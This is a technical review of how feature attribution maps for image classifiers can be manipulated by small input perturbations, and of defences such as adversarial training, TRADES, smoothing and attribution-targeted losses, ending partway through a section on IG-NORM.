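# Adversarial training and certified defences for the robustness of feature attributions

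## Attribution maps, the attacks on them and the measures of change

A feature attribution, or attribution map, is a vector of scores for how much each input feature contributed to one prediction of one model. For example, an image classifier is a neural network that turns pixel values into one score per label and predicts the label with the highest score. An attribution for one of its predictions has a number for every pixel, and people usually view it as a heat map over the image. Developers use these maps to find out why a network makes mistakes, and a doctor could use one to see which part of a scan led to a predicted diagnosis.

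Changes to an image that are too small to see can often move the high scores in its attribution map to another part of the picture without changing the predicted label. Some researchers train the network to keep its maps stable, using a form of adversarial training (training on inputs that an attack has altered). Others look for a certificate, a proof that no input change below a given size can change the map by more than a given amount. Both approaches rely on a handful of attribution methods, one attack problem and a few measures of how far a map has moved.

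### Three attribution methods

Write S(x) for the score that a network computes for its predicted label on input x. If S were linear, S(x) = w·x + b, the importance of a pixel would simply be the size of its weight in w. Deep networks are far from linear, but close to any particular image a linear approximation holds, and its weights are the partial derivatives of S. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built the gradient saliency map on this:

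g(x) = |∂S(x)/∂x|

A gradient saliency map measures how strongly the network's score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Computing it takes a single backward pass. For colour images, the map uses the largest of the three channel values at each pixel.

Because the gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change in the input, a saliency map can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example with a ReLU, the most common building block of these networks, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1, so x matters. But f is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and the saliency map gives x no importance.

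Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. It collects gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients (IG) measures each feature's share of the change in score between the baseline and the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the rest, so it averages ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in f. IG scores always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral. Because IG multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a pixel that equals the baseline scores zero, so with a black baseline, a black ball on a white background gets no attribution.

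SmoothGrad attacks a different problem, the speckled look of raw gradient maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the image many times and average the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ g(x + ηₖ), with each ηₖ drawn from a Gaussian distribution N(0, σ²)

SmoothGrad averages the attribution maps of many randomly perturbed copies of an input x, so it measures the average sensitivity of the score over images near x. In the SmoothGrad paper, noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and using more than about 50 copies brought little visible gain. The aim was cleaner pictures rather than robustness, and the results were judged by eye. Some of the later certificates nevertheless depend on this kind of averaging.

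Their reason for trying it also helps introduce the attacks. They took one image, drew one small noise vector, and followed the derivatives for a single pixel along the line from the clean image to the noisy one. The two ends looked identical to a person and the network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the derivatives changed sharply. The gradient of an ordinary network varies this much between images that look the same, even without an attack.

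### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attribution attack goes looking for the worst of these swings. With g for the attribution map, δ for the change to the input and D for some measure of how different two maps are, the problem is:

maximise D(g(x), g(x + δ)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and label(x + δ) = label(x)

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to each pixel. Under the ℓ2 norm, it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over thousands.

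The condition that the predicted label stays the same separates this problem from the older one of adversarial examples, where the attacker wants a wrong prediction. An attribution map should change when the prediction changes. In *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on gradient-based attributions, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) call for maps that hardly react to a small change that leaves the decision the same, but change visibly when an attack flips the decision.

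Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, posed the problem in this form, with the ℓ∞ norm. Their algorithm starts from the clean image, computes the direction in which D grows fastest, moves every pixel a small step up or down accordingly, and clips the result back into the budget. After 300 such steps it returns the image with the largest D among those that kept the original label. They tried three versions of D:

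- the top-k attack drains importance from the k pixels that scored highest at the start;
- the mass-center attack moves the centre of gravity of the heat map as far as possible;
- the targeted attack piles importance into a region that the attacker picks.

They ran these attacks against gradient saliency maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input). The main test used a pre-trained network, SqueezeNet, and 512 correctly classified pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. No attack changed a predicted label, and confidence in the label barely moved. In one targeted example, the network still classifies the image as a trailer truck, but the heat map now highlights a cloud above the truck.

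As a control, Ghorbani and colleagues changed every pixel at random by plus or minus 8 (pixel values normally run from 0 to 255). On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three methods. The top-k and mass-center attacks did far more damage. Integrated gradients held up best, and maps for the much smaller images of CIFAR-10, another standard collection, held up better than those for ImageNet. Ghorbani and colleagues observe that random noise changed local pockets of the maps but did not substantially change their overall shape, so a heat map can look much the same even when the overlap is below 30%. The displacement of the centre of gravity tracked what people see more closely than the overlap did.

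Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can do more than scramble a map: they can choose the new one. With f for the vector of network outputs and t for the map the attacker wants, they minimise

‖g(x + δ) − t‖² + γ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

by gradient descent on the image. The left-hand term pulls the map towards the target and the other holds the outputs in place, with γ setting the balance between them. For each of six attribution methods they took 100 random images from ImageNet and a pre-trained VGG-16 network, and used the map of some unrelated image as the target. A picture of a dog ends up with the explanation of a cat. In another demonstration the heat map spells out the sentence "this explanation was manipulated".

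Every perturbed image kept its label, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001. The attack gave comparable results for the gradient map on three other network architectures. Unlike the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, this one has no fixed budget ε. Dombrowski and colleagues instead checked afterwards, by eye and with similarity scores, that the altered images resembled the originals. The experiment therefore shows that hardly visible changes can produce arbitrary maps, but it does not measure how much the maps can be changed at a given ε.

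### What is at stake for someone who reads the map

Ghorbani and colleagues describe a scenario in which a network classifies a pathology image as malignant and the map highlights one section of tissue. The clinician then investigates that section further and may even biopsy it. If the map for an almost identical image, also classified as malignant, highlights a different section, the clinician could be guided to the wrong tissue even though the prediction is robust. An attacker could cause such a change deliberately, and anyone who monitored only the labels would not notice. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, add that medical users often lack the machine learning expertise that might make them suspicious. Both papers argue about what could happen, and neither reports a case from a clinic.

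Ghorbani and colleagues reject the conclusion that the attribution methods are broken. On the definitions above, I think they are right, because a saliency map measures the network's sensitivity at one particular input, and it does so correctly both before and after the perturbation.

The fragility of attribution maps comes from the network, so a defence can either change the network or replace the map with one that averages out the fluctuations. It also follows that a stable map is not necessarily more faithful to what the model actually uses.

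### Why the attack needs second derivatives

To improve δ step by step, an attacker needs to know how the map changes with the input. The saliency map is a first derivative of S, so its rate of change is a second derivative. To first order, ∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of S. A linear model has H = 0, so its saliency map is the same for every input and no perturbation can change it.

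Ghorbani and colleagues use a small model to argue that high dimension makes attribution maps more fragile. Let S(x) = q(w·x) for some curved function q. Its gradient is q′(w·x) times w, and a perturbation δ changes each feature's score by a relative amount of (w·δ) × q″/q′. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, w·δ becomes ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of pixels when the length of w is fixed. The model explains how small changes add up, but not how a map gets rearranged, because its gradient is always a multiple of w and so all the scores grow or shrink together and keep their order. To rearrange the map, a network has to combine several such units with different weights.

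ReLU networks pose a practical obstacle to gradient-based attacks because they are piecewise linear, so their second derivative is zero wherever it exists. The saliency map is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the borders, so an attacker who differentiates it to find the direction of steepest change gets zero. Integrated gradients still have some nonzero derivative because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, but the part that should come through the gradients is also computed as zero.

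Both teams get around this by replacing ReLU during the attack with Softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βz))

For large β, Softplus closely approximates the ReLU, but its second derivative is positive everywhere, peaking at β/4 at the ReLU's kink. The attacker computes the perturbation on the Softplus version and then tests it on the original ReLU network, where it also works. Dombrowski and colleagues got slightly better results by raising β from 10 to 100 during the search. For integrated gradients, the substitution has some theoretical support. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the attributions of ReLU networks coincide with those of their Softplus approximations.

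The same parameter β appears in the geometric explanation that gave Dombrowski and colleagues' paper its title. The inputs to which the network gives the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, an attacker can move the input a short distance along it and turn the gradient a long way without changing the score. For Softplus networks, under some conditions on the gradient, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the normalised gradient changes by at most βC times the distance moved along the surface, where C depends on the network's weights.

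A lower β therefore lowers the bound on how much an attack can change the map. They propose computing the map, but not the prediction, on a copy of the network with β around 1. In their tests, this map resisted attacks much better than the plain map, even when the attack targeted the smoothed version directly. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. They use the bound to motivate the smoothing but do not derive from it a guaranteed similarity for a given image and budget.

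### Measuring how far a map has moved

Most of the results in this field come down to one of three numbers.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two maps have in common. It ignores order within the top k and everything outside it.

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, looks at every pair of features and asks whether both maps put the pair in the same order. With d features and no ties,

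τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (d(d − 1)/2)

so it runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical order. A swap between two irrelevant background pixels counts as much as a swap at the very top.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two maps, written as vectors u and v, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.

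These measures can disagree widely about the same change. Suppose an attack changes a map from (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) to (4, 5, 1, 2, 3). The two highest-scoring features are the same in both, so top-2 overlap is 100%. Of the ten pairs, six keep their order and four do not, so τ = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. The cosine similarity is 50/55, or about 0.91. Judged by top-2 overlap there is no damage, by τ the damage is heavy, and by cosine similarity it is slight. Cosine similarity cannot be negative when all entries are positive, and even a complete reversal to (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), with τ = −1, scores 0.64. A cosine similarity of 0.6 between such maps is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

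Cosine similarity has a big practical advantage over τ because it is differentiable. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, argue that it is also a good substitute for τ. They show three altered maps at the same ℓ1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) from the original, whose τ values differ widely while the cosine follows τ. They also prove that a higher cosine goes with a higher expected τ for maps without negative scores that are linked by a particular sequence of swaps and reductions. Because this result concerns an average, it does not guarantee the same relationship for a single pair of maps, like the one above.

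Kendall figures need checking before they are compared across papers, since some authors describe the measure as the share of agreeing pairs. Wang and Kong call it "the proportion of order alignment" in their introduction, but their formula subtracts the disagreeing pairs. In the example, the share is 60% and τ is 0.2. Without ties, τ is twice the share minus one, so a share of 50% means no correlation. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) adds to the confusion by reporting both top-k overlap and Kendall's correlation as percentages. Its attack settings are a useful reference point, with ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and k = 100 for small images such as those of CIFAR-10 or 1,000 for a set of larger flower photographs.

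Wang and Kong report in their 2024 paper that, under an ℓ2 attack on a model with standard training, gradient saliency maps have a top-k overlap of 0.34 and a τ of 0.15, while integrated gradients have 0.47 and 0.17. Smoothing the maps without changing the network raises these values to 0.53 and 0.38 for integrated gradients, but only to 0.39 and 0.17 for saliency maps.

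## What adversarial training for correct labels does to attribution maps

Smoothing averages attribution maps without changing the network. The other option is to change the network, and the standard method is label-only adversarial training, which predates attribution attacks. It trains the network to keep the correct label on inputs perturbed to cause a wrong one. Its loss has no term for the attribution map, so any change to the map is a side effect.

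As a side effect, adversarial training for correct labels usually makes saliency maps visibly less speckled and makes them follow the object more closely. It is much less clear whether the maps are also harder to attack, since one experiment found almost no gain in robustness and another found a large one.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise the average loss L(x, y; θ) over images x with correct labels y. Adversarial training first replaces each image with the version that gives the highest loss within a perturbation budget:

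minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

For a deep network, no formula gives the inner maximum of this min-max objective, so training approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD is the same step-and-clip search as in the attribution attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, but it maximises the loss instead of the distance D between maps, and it starts from a random point within the budget. After a set number of steps, training updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary data.

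In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, for example, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) ran 40 such steps for each batch of CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, is a variant with two separate terms:

CE(f(x), y) + β × KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the network's vector of label probabilities, and CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they move apart. The second term penalises any change in the output between the clean image and the perturbed one, and β sets the weight of this penalty relative to the cross-entropy. Wang and Kong, who tested TRADES on attribution maps, write the cross-entropy on the perturbed image instead of the clean one, but in both versions the loss depends only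 on the network's outputs.

### From the worst case to a penalty on the gradient

For a small perturbation, a linear approximation of the loss is enough to work out how much damage an attacker can do:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. The best choice is +ε wherever the gradient is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. Each pixel then adds ε times the absolute value of its derivative, and the total is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). To first order, adversarial training therefore minimises

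L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁

An ℓ2 budget gives ε‖∇L(x)‖₂ instead, because the best ℓ2 perturbation points straight along the gradient.

The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, while a saliency map shows the gradient of the score S. In a network with two labels and the loss L = log(1 + exp(−S)), where S is the score for the correct label and p its probability, the chain rule gives ∇L = −(1 − p)∇S. Training therefore also shrinks the gradient shown in the saliency map. The pressure to shrink it is strong for images with low p and almost absent for images that the network already classifies correctly with near certainty.

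An ℓ1 penalty also tends to concentrate the gradient on a few pixels. If pixel 2 is always half as bright as pixel 1, a linear score that must equal the brightness of pixel 1 can use any weights with w₁ + w₂/2 = 1. Among these, the ℓ1 norm is smallest at (1, 0), which drops the fainter pixel, while the ℓ2 norm is smallest at (0.8, 0.4), which gives the fainter pixel half the weight of pixel 1. The two models make identical predictions on such images, but the ℓ1 model has a sparser saliency map.

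### What the theory of sparse maps covers

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) credits Tsipras and colleagues (2019), among others, with observing that the saliency maps of adversarially trained networks line up with features that people find relevant. Etmann and colleagues (2019) and Chalasani and colleagues (2020) then gave justifications, but only for linear classifiers. Chalasani and colleagues also measured how much sparser ℓ∞ training makes the maps.

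Lunk and colleagues extend the theory to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two labels. They study a training objective with three parts: the ordinary loss, a penalty on how far the score can move towards the wrong label within the budget, and weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. Then they let the number of training examples and hidden units grow while ε and the weight decay shrink at matching rates. In the limit, the best solutions approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Where several classifiers tie for that, the limit is one that minimises

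average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α × [f]

where f is now the network's single score, [f] is the least weight decay that any network needs to represent f, and α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to ε.

So the ℓ∞ budget helps determine which of several equally accurate classifiers training selects. For example, Lunk and colleagues built a two-dimensional dataset with a central square in which both labels are equally likely, so all boundaries through the square are equally accurate. With an ℓ∞ budget, the boundary inside the square runs parallel to the axes, so the gradient has only one sizeable component. With an ℓ2 budget, the boundary runs roughly diagonally, and both components are sizeable.

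The theorem's conditions differ from those of practical training. It requires ε to approach zero and weight decay to stay in fixed proportion to ε, assumes that training finds a nearly optimal solution, and does not cover deep networks. Its objective matches that of standard adversarial training only for special losses. For cross-entropy, the two objectives are closely related and gave similar results in the paper's experiments. A small average ℓ1 norm favours sparse gradients but does not guarantee any particular number of zeros.

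Adversarial training also made gradients sparser in experiments. On CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and ships, the gradients of a network with one hidden layer of 4,096 units had a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective from the theorem. Hoyer sparsity is 0 when all entries of a vector have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. It ignores overall scale, whereas the simpler measure, the share of entries below a fixed threshold, goes up whenever the whole gradient shrinks, even if its pattern stays the same.

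Larger training budgets also gave sparser gradients in two deep networks, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With an ℓ2 budget, Hoyer sparsity barely changed and even fell as ε increased. Since ℓ2 adversarial training did make the network more robust, this is good evidence that the ℓ1 penalty, rather than robustness itself, causes the sparsity. The gradients are sparse only in a loose sense, because most entries in the ImageNet network are very small but very few are exactly zero.

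### Cleaner, sparser and stable are different claims

Discussions of adversarial training often conflate three claims about attribution maps: that they look better to people, that they are concentrated on fewer pixels, and that they are harder for an attacker to change. Evidence for either of the first two claims is not evidence for the third.

Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient saliency maps from 1 to 5 for 20 images, half from CIFAR-10 and half from Fashion-MNIST. Participants gave maps from ordinary networks an average of 2.08 for providing sufficient information to understand the decision, and maps from adversarially trained networks 2.99. The averages for whether the map made them trust the classification were 2.02 and 3.08. Participants preferred the maps from adversarially trained networks, though their comments often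 called these maps "sharper but incomplete". They saw only one map per image from each network, so their ratings could not measure instability.

Adversarial training also made attribution maps sparser. Bhusal and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini index, which, like Hoyer sparsity, runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single non-zero entry. For gradient maps, it rose from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette, a ten-label subset of ImageNet. Integrated gradients were sparser to begin with and gained between 0.03 and 0.10. The small gain on ImageNette fits the gradient-penalty argument, because the penalty is proportional to the training budget ε, which was 1/255 there instead of 0.1. The ImageNette network was barely robust even after this training. Its accuracy under a PGD attack on the labels was 12.2%, compared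 with 54.3% for the CIFAR-10 network.

A map can be as sparse as possible and still be unstable. If an attack turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0, 0), the Gini index does not change, but the cosine similarity and top-1 overlap between the two maps are both 0.

Adversarial training does fairly well on faithfulness. Bhusal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels step by step and measured how far the model's output fell. A larger fall suggests that the map had identified pixels the model relies on. With integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the average fall was 0.49 with adversarial training and 0.42 without it. On Fashion-MNIST there was practically no difference. However, these figures compare different networks, and one network can react more to missing pixels for reasons unrelated to its maps.

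### A steady output can hide an unsteady gradient

It is tempting to reason that a network whose output barely moves under perturbation must also have a gradient that barely moves. A function of one variable is enough to refute this:

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The sine term changes the output by at most 0.01 in either direction, but the slope, f′(x) = 1 + 10 cos(1000x), ranges from −9 to 11. Between x = 0 and x = 0.00314, the slope falls from 11 to about −9 while the output rises by about 0.003.

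With a second input, the same ripple can change which feature is most important in the attribution map. Let S(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 sin(1000x₁). At x₁ = 0 the gradient is (11, 1), so the first feature dominates. At x₁ = 0.00167 the gradient is (0, 1), so the second feature has all the importance. The score changes by less than 0.012 between these points, but the cosine similarity between the two maps is only 0.09.

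Adversarial training puts little pressure on the model to flatten this ripple, although the gradient-penalty argument seems to imply that a slope of 11 would be heavily penalised. That argument relies on a linear approximation, which holds only for perturbations much smaller than the ripple, which repeats about every 0.006. For ε = 0.1, the linear approximation at the steepest point predicts that an attacker can raise f by 1.1, but the attacker can raise it by at most 0.12, compared with 0.1 without the ripple. PGD searches the whole budget for the actual worst case, which the ripple barely changes.

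Smaller gradients are not necessarily more stable. Top-k overlap, Kendall's τ and cosine similarity do not depend on the overall scale of a map, so if training only divided every gradient of a network by ten, all three measures would stay the same.

What does limit change is curvature, as in the bound by Dombrowski and colleagues. For a model with a single unit, S(x) = H(w·x), Bhusal and colleagues prove that the gradient changes by at most

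sup|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

where sup|H″| is the largest second derivative of H in absolute value. For the function f above this is 10,000, so a move of 0.00314 could change the slope by up to 31. The actual change is 20. Label-only training can lower the bound by shrinking the weights w, but it has no term for H″. The bound is also about the length of the change, and in a model with one unit the map never changes direction anyway, so it gives no limit on how far a deep network's map can be rearranged.

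A stable output partly protects integrated gradients, because completeness means their sum changes only as much as the output does. If the model has only one input feature, that feature's attribution is therefore as stable as the output. But with thousands of pixels, an attacker can still shift importance from one pixel to another while the sum stays nearly constant.

The training objective does not rule out such ripples, but adversarially trained networks may not have them. The only way to find out is to attack the attribution maps.

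### Two attacks with different results

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, tested this directly on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. They trained one simple network in the ordinary way and another with ℓ2 adversarial training for labels. Then they attacked the gradient saliency maps of both with an ℓ2 version of the top-k attack by Ghorbani and colleagues. The attack uses several random starts and shortens any step that would change the label.

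On average over the test set, 57.3% of the top pixels survived in the ordinary network and 58.5% in the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's saliency maps had high visual quality, as earlier work had predicted, but they were only slightly more stable than the ordinary network's.

Wang and Kong (2024) got very different results on CIFAR-10. For integrated gradients without smoothing, Kendall's τ under attack was 0.17 for a standard model and 0.50 for a TRADES model.

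| | Levine and colleagues | Wang and Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Data and network | MNIST, small convolutional network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
| Training for labels | ℓ2 adversarial training | TRADES |
| Attribution map | gradient saliency map | integrated gradients |
| Attack | ℓ2, aimed at the top k | ℓ2, aimed at the top k |
| k | a quarter of the pixels | 1,000 |
| Top-k overlap, standard model | 57.3% | 47% |
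| Top-k overlap, label-trained model | 58.5% | 68% |
| Kendall's τ, standard and label-trained | not reported | 0.17 and 0.50 |

Wang and Kong's appendix again describes Kendall's measure as the share of pairs that agree, but the figures make sense only as τ. A share of 0.17 would mean that the attack had reversed 83% of pairs, which does not fit with 47% of the top features staying in place.

Neither the choice of measure nor the attribution method explains the disagreement. Top-k overlap also improved a lot on CIFAR-10, and for plain saliency maps, the kind that Levine and colleagues attacked, Wang and Kong report a rise in τ from 0.15 to 0.46 and in top-k overlap from 34% to 64.5%. The initial 34% is close to the overlap expected by chance, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and two unrelated rankings would share about 33% of their top 1,000. On MNIST, with k at a quarter of the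 pixels, the overlap expected by chance is 25%, and even the ordinary network was well above that.

The size of the attack is a more promising explanation. Levine and colleagues allowed perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 10, in units of the standard deviation of pixel intensity. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so in these units a typical digit lies about √784 = 28 away from a uniform image of average brightness. The attacker could cover more than a third of that distance. Adversarial training protects at best within roughly the budget of the training attack, which a perturbation this large may exceed. Wang and Kong give 200 steps of size 0.1 for their attack but state no budget for these results, so the sizes of the two attacks can't be compared directly.

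Requiring attribution attacks to keep the label could also hide a benefit of adversarial training. An ordinary network changes its label easily, which rules out many perturbations. An adversarially trained network keeps its label over a wider region, so the attacker has more perturbations to choose from. This larger choice could partly offset any gain in the map's stability under a fixed perturbation. The effect should be strongest with a large perturbation budget, as on MNIST, but neither paper measured it.

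That leaves the training method, the data and the network. TRADES penalises every change in the output probabilities, even one that leaves the label correct, and this may smooth the network more than training against wrong labels does. The MNIST network uses Softplus units instead of ReLU, so it was already smooth and may have had less to gain. It could still improve, since a loss that includes the attribution map raised the overlap on MNIST above 80% under the same attack.

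Neither paper varies these factors one at a time, so the cause remains unclear. The MNIST result shows that robust labels and good-looking maps do not guarantee robust maps. The CIFAR-10 result shows that label-only training can help a good deal, at least against the attack Wang and Kong tried. A method designed for attributions should therefore have to beat TRADES, not just an ordinary network, before anyone credits the improvement to its attribution term.

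### Stability under noise and stability relative to the output

Bhusal and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training on attribution maps depends on what one compares the change in the map with. They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette with and without ℓ∞ adversarial training, and evaluated them on 1,000 test images per dataset that all the networks classified correctly.

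Their measure of input-side stability adds Gaussian noise to an image without changing the predicted label and compares the maps for the clean and noisy images using the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM scores how alike two pictures are in local brightness, contrast and structure. Adversarial training raised SSIM on all three datasets, and the maps of ordinary networks degraded fastest as the noise grew. Random noise does much less damage than an attack of the same size, so these results are weak evidence about the worst case.

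For output-side stability they used relative output stability (ROS). With φ for the attribution map and z for the vector of label scores,

ROS(x) = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, c)

The maximum runs over images x′ in a small ℓ∞ neighbourhood of x that get the same label, the division by φ(x) is entry by entry, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. ROS is high when the map changes a lot, relative to its own values, while the scores change little. Lower is better, and adversarial training made it worse in all six comparisons:

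| ROS (lower is better) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette, gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

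Bhusal and colleagues read this as a trade-off in which adversarial training makes maps sparser and steadier under noise, but the maps can fluctuate even when the output hardly changes. The numbers are compatible with that, but they do not establish that the maps fluctuate more than before. ROS divides the change in the map by the change in the scores, and adversarial training works by making the change in the scores smaller. Suppose a map changes by 40% while the scores change by 0.5, for a ratio of 0.8. If training reduces these changes to 30% and 0.25, the ROS worsens to 1.2 even though the map has become more stable.

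Sparsity has the same effect. Because each entry is divided by the corresponding entry of φ(x), a pixel with a score near zero can contribute a very large relative change, and adversarial training creates many such pixels. Adversarial training seems to steady the output more than the map. This agrees with the sine example, but it does not establish how far the map can move within a given ε.

The last column of the table shows the paper's remedy, which adds smoothing inside the network during adversarial training. After the first block of layers, a small Gaussian filter blurs each feature map (the grid of activations that a layer passes on). A learned layer mixes the blurred maps, and the network adds the result to the originals. This lowered ROS in every row and barely changed sparsity, but ROS stayed above the level of ordinary training. A possible exception is integrated gradients on CIFAR-10,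 where another table in the paper gives an ROS of 4.16 instead of 4.36, which would be better than ordinary training. Replacing the Gaussian filter with a median filter had mixed results. On Fashion-MNIST, it lowered ROS to 10.01 for gradient maps but raised it to 11.94 for integrated gradients.

When the 65 participants saw all three maps of an image side by side, 58% chose the map from the network with the smoothing block as the most comprehensible, 27% chose the one from plain adversarial training and 15% chose the one from the ordinary network. Bhusal and colleagues did not run an attribution attack on any of these networks, so it is still unclear whether the block also makes the maps harder to manipulate.

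## Training directly against attribution attacks

Attribution-targeted training adds a term to the loss that grows when the attribution map changes under perturbation. Researchers proposed several such terms between 2019 and 2022, and most made maps harder to attack than label-only adversarial training did. The gains vary a lot with the data and the network, however, and IG-NORM, one of the best-known losses, gained almost nothing over TRADES when Wang and Kong compared them on CIFAR-10. A result from 2026 suggests that ordinary training with a larger learning rate gives some of the same stability without an extra term.

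### One training step

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, wrote the problem in a general form that covers most of these methods. With L for the classification loss, A for the attribution map, d for a measure of dissimilarity and λ for the weight of the new term, their method AAT minimises the average of

L(x, y) + λ × [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of d(A(x + δ), A(x)) ]

A single training step then goes as follows:

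1. Compute the map A(x) for the clean image.
2. Search for the perturbation that maximises d, with the same step-and-clip procedure as in an attribution attack. Ivankay and colleagues take seven steps and stop early if the predicted label changes.
3. Compute the map A(x + δ) for the perturbed image, and from it the penalty λd.
4. Change the network's weights in the direction that lowers L + λd.

The last step is more complicated than in ordinary training because the map is already a derivative with respect to the pixels, and training must differentiate it again with respect to the weights. In a one-pixel model S(x) = ax + bx², for example, the gradient is a + 2bx. A perturbation δ changes the gradient by 2bδ, so an ℓ1 penalty on the change is 2|b||δ|. Minimising this penalty pushes b towards zero, which removes the curvature without affecting the linear term ax. In a deep network, every weight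 affects both the curvature and the linear part, so the penalty competes with the classification loss.

The repeated differentiation also accounts for most of the computation. Each search step needs a map and then a second backward pass through the computation of that map. Integrated gradients multiplies this work by the number of points sampled between the baseline and the input. With 50 points and seven search steps, one training step involves nine maps, or 450 input gradients per image, before counting the second backward passes. Ordinary training needs one backward pass per step.

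ReLU networks again need the Softplus substitution because their second derivatives are zero. Ivankay and colleagues use Softplus only to compute the second derivatives, so the attribution maps are still those of the ReLU network.

They also propose a variant, AdvAAT, which searches for the perturbation that maximises L(x + δ, y) + λd and trains on it. AdvAAT therefore trains for stable labels and stable attribution maps together, whereas AAT computes the classification loss on clean images only.

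In 2019, Levine and colleagues applied adversarial training to gradient saliency maps. On MNIST, this raised the overlap under attack above 80%, whereas label-only training had barely helped. They give no certificate for this network, so the figure holds only for the attack they ran.

### An ℓ1 penalty counts harmless changes

Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, proposed IG-NORM, which later papers use as the standard point of comparison:

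L(x, y) + λ × [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖IG(x, x + δ)‖₁ ]

Here IG(x, x + δ) stands for integrated gradients with the clean image as the baseline and the perturbed image as the input. A variant, IG-SUM-NORM, also computes the classification loss on the perturbed image.

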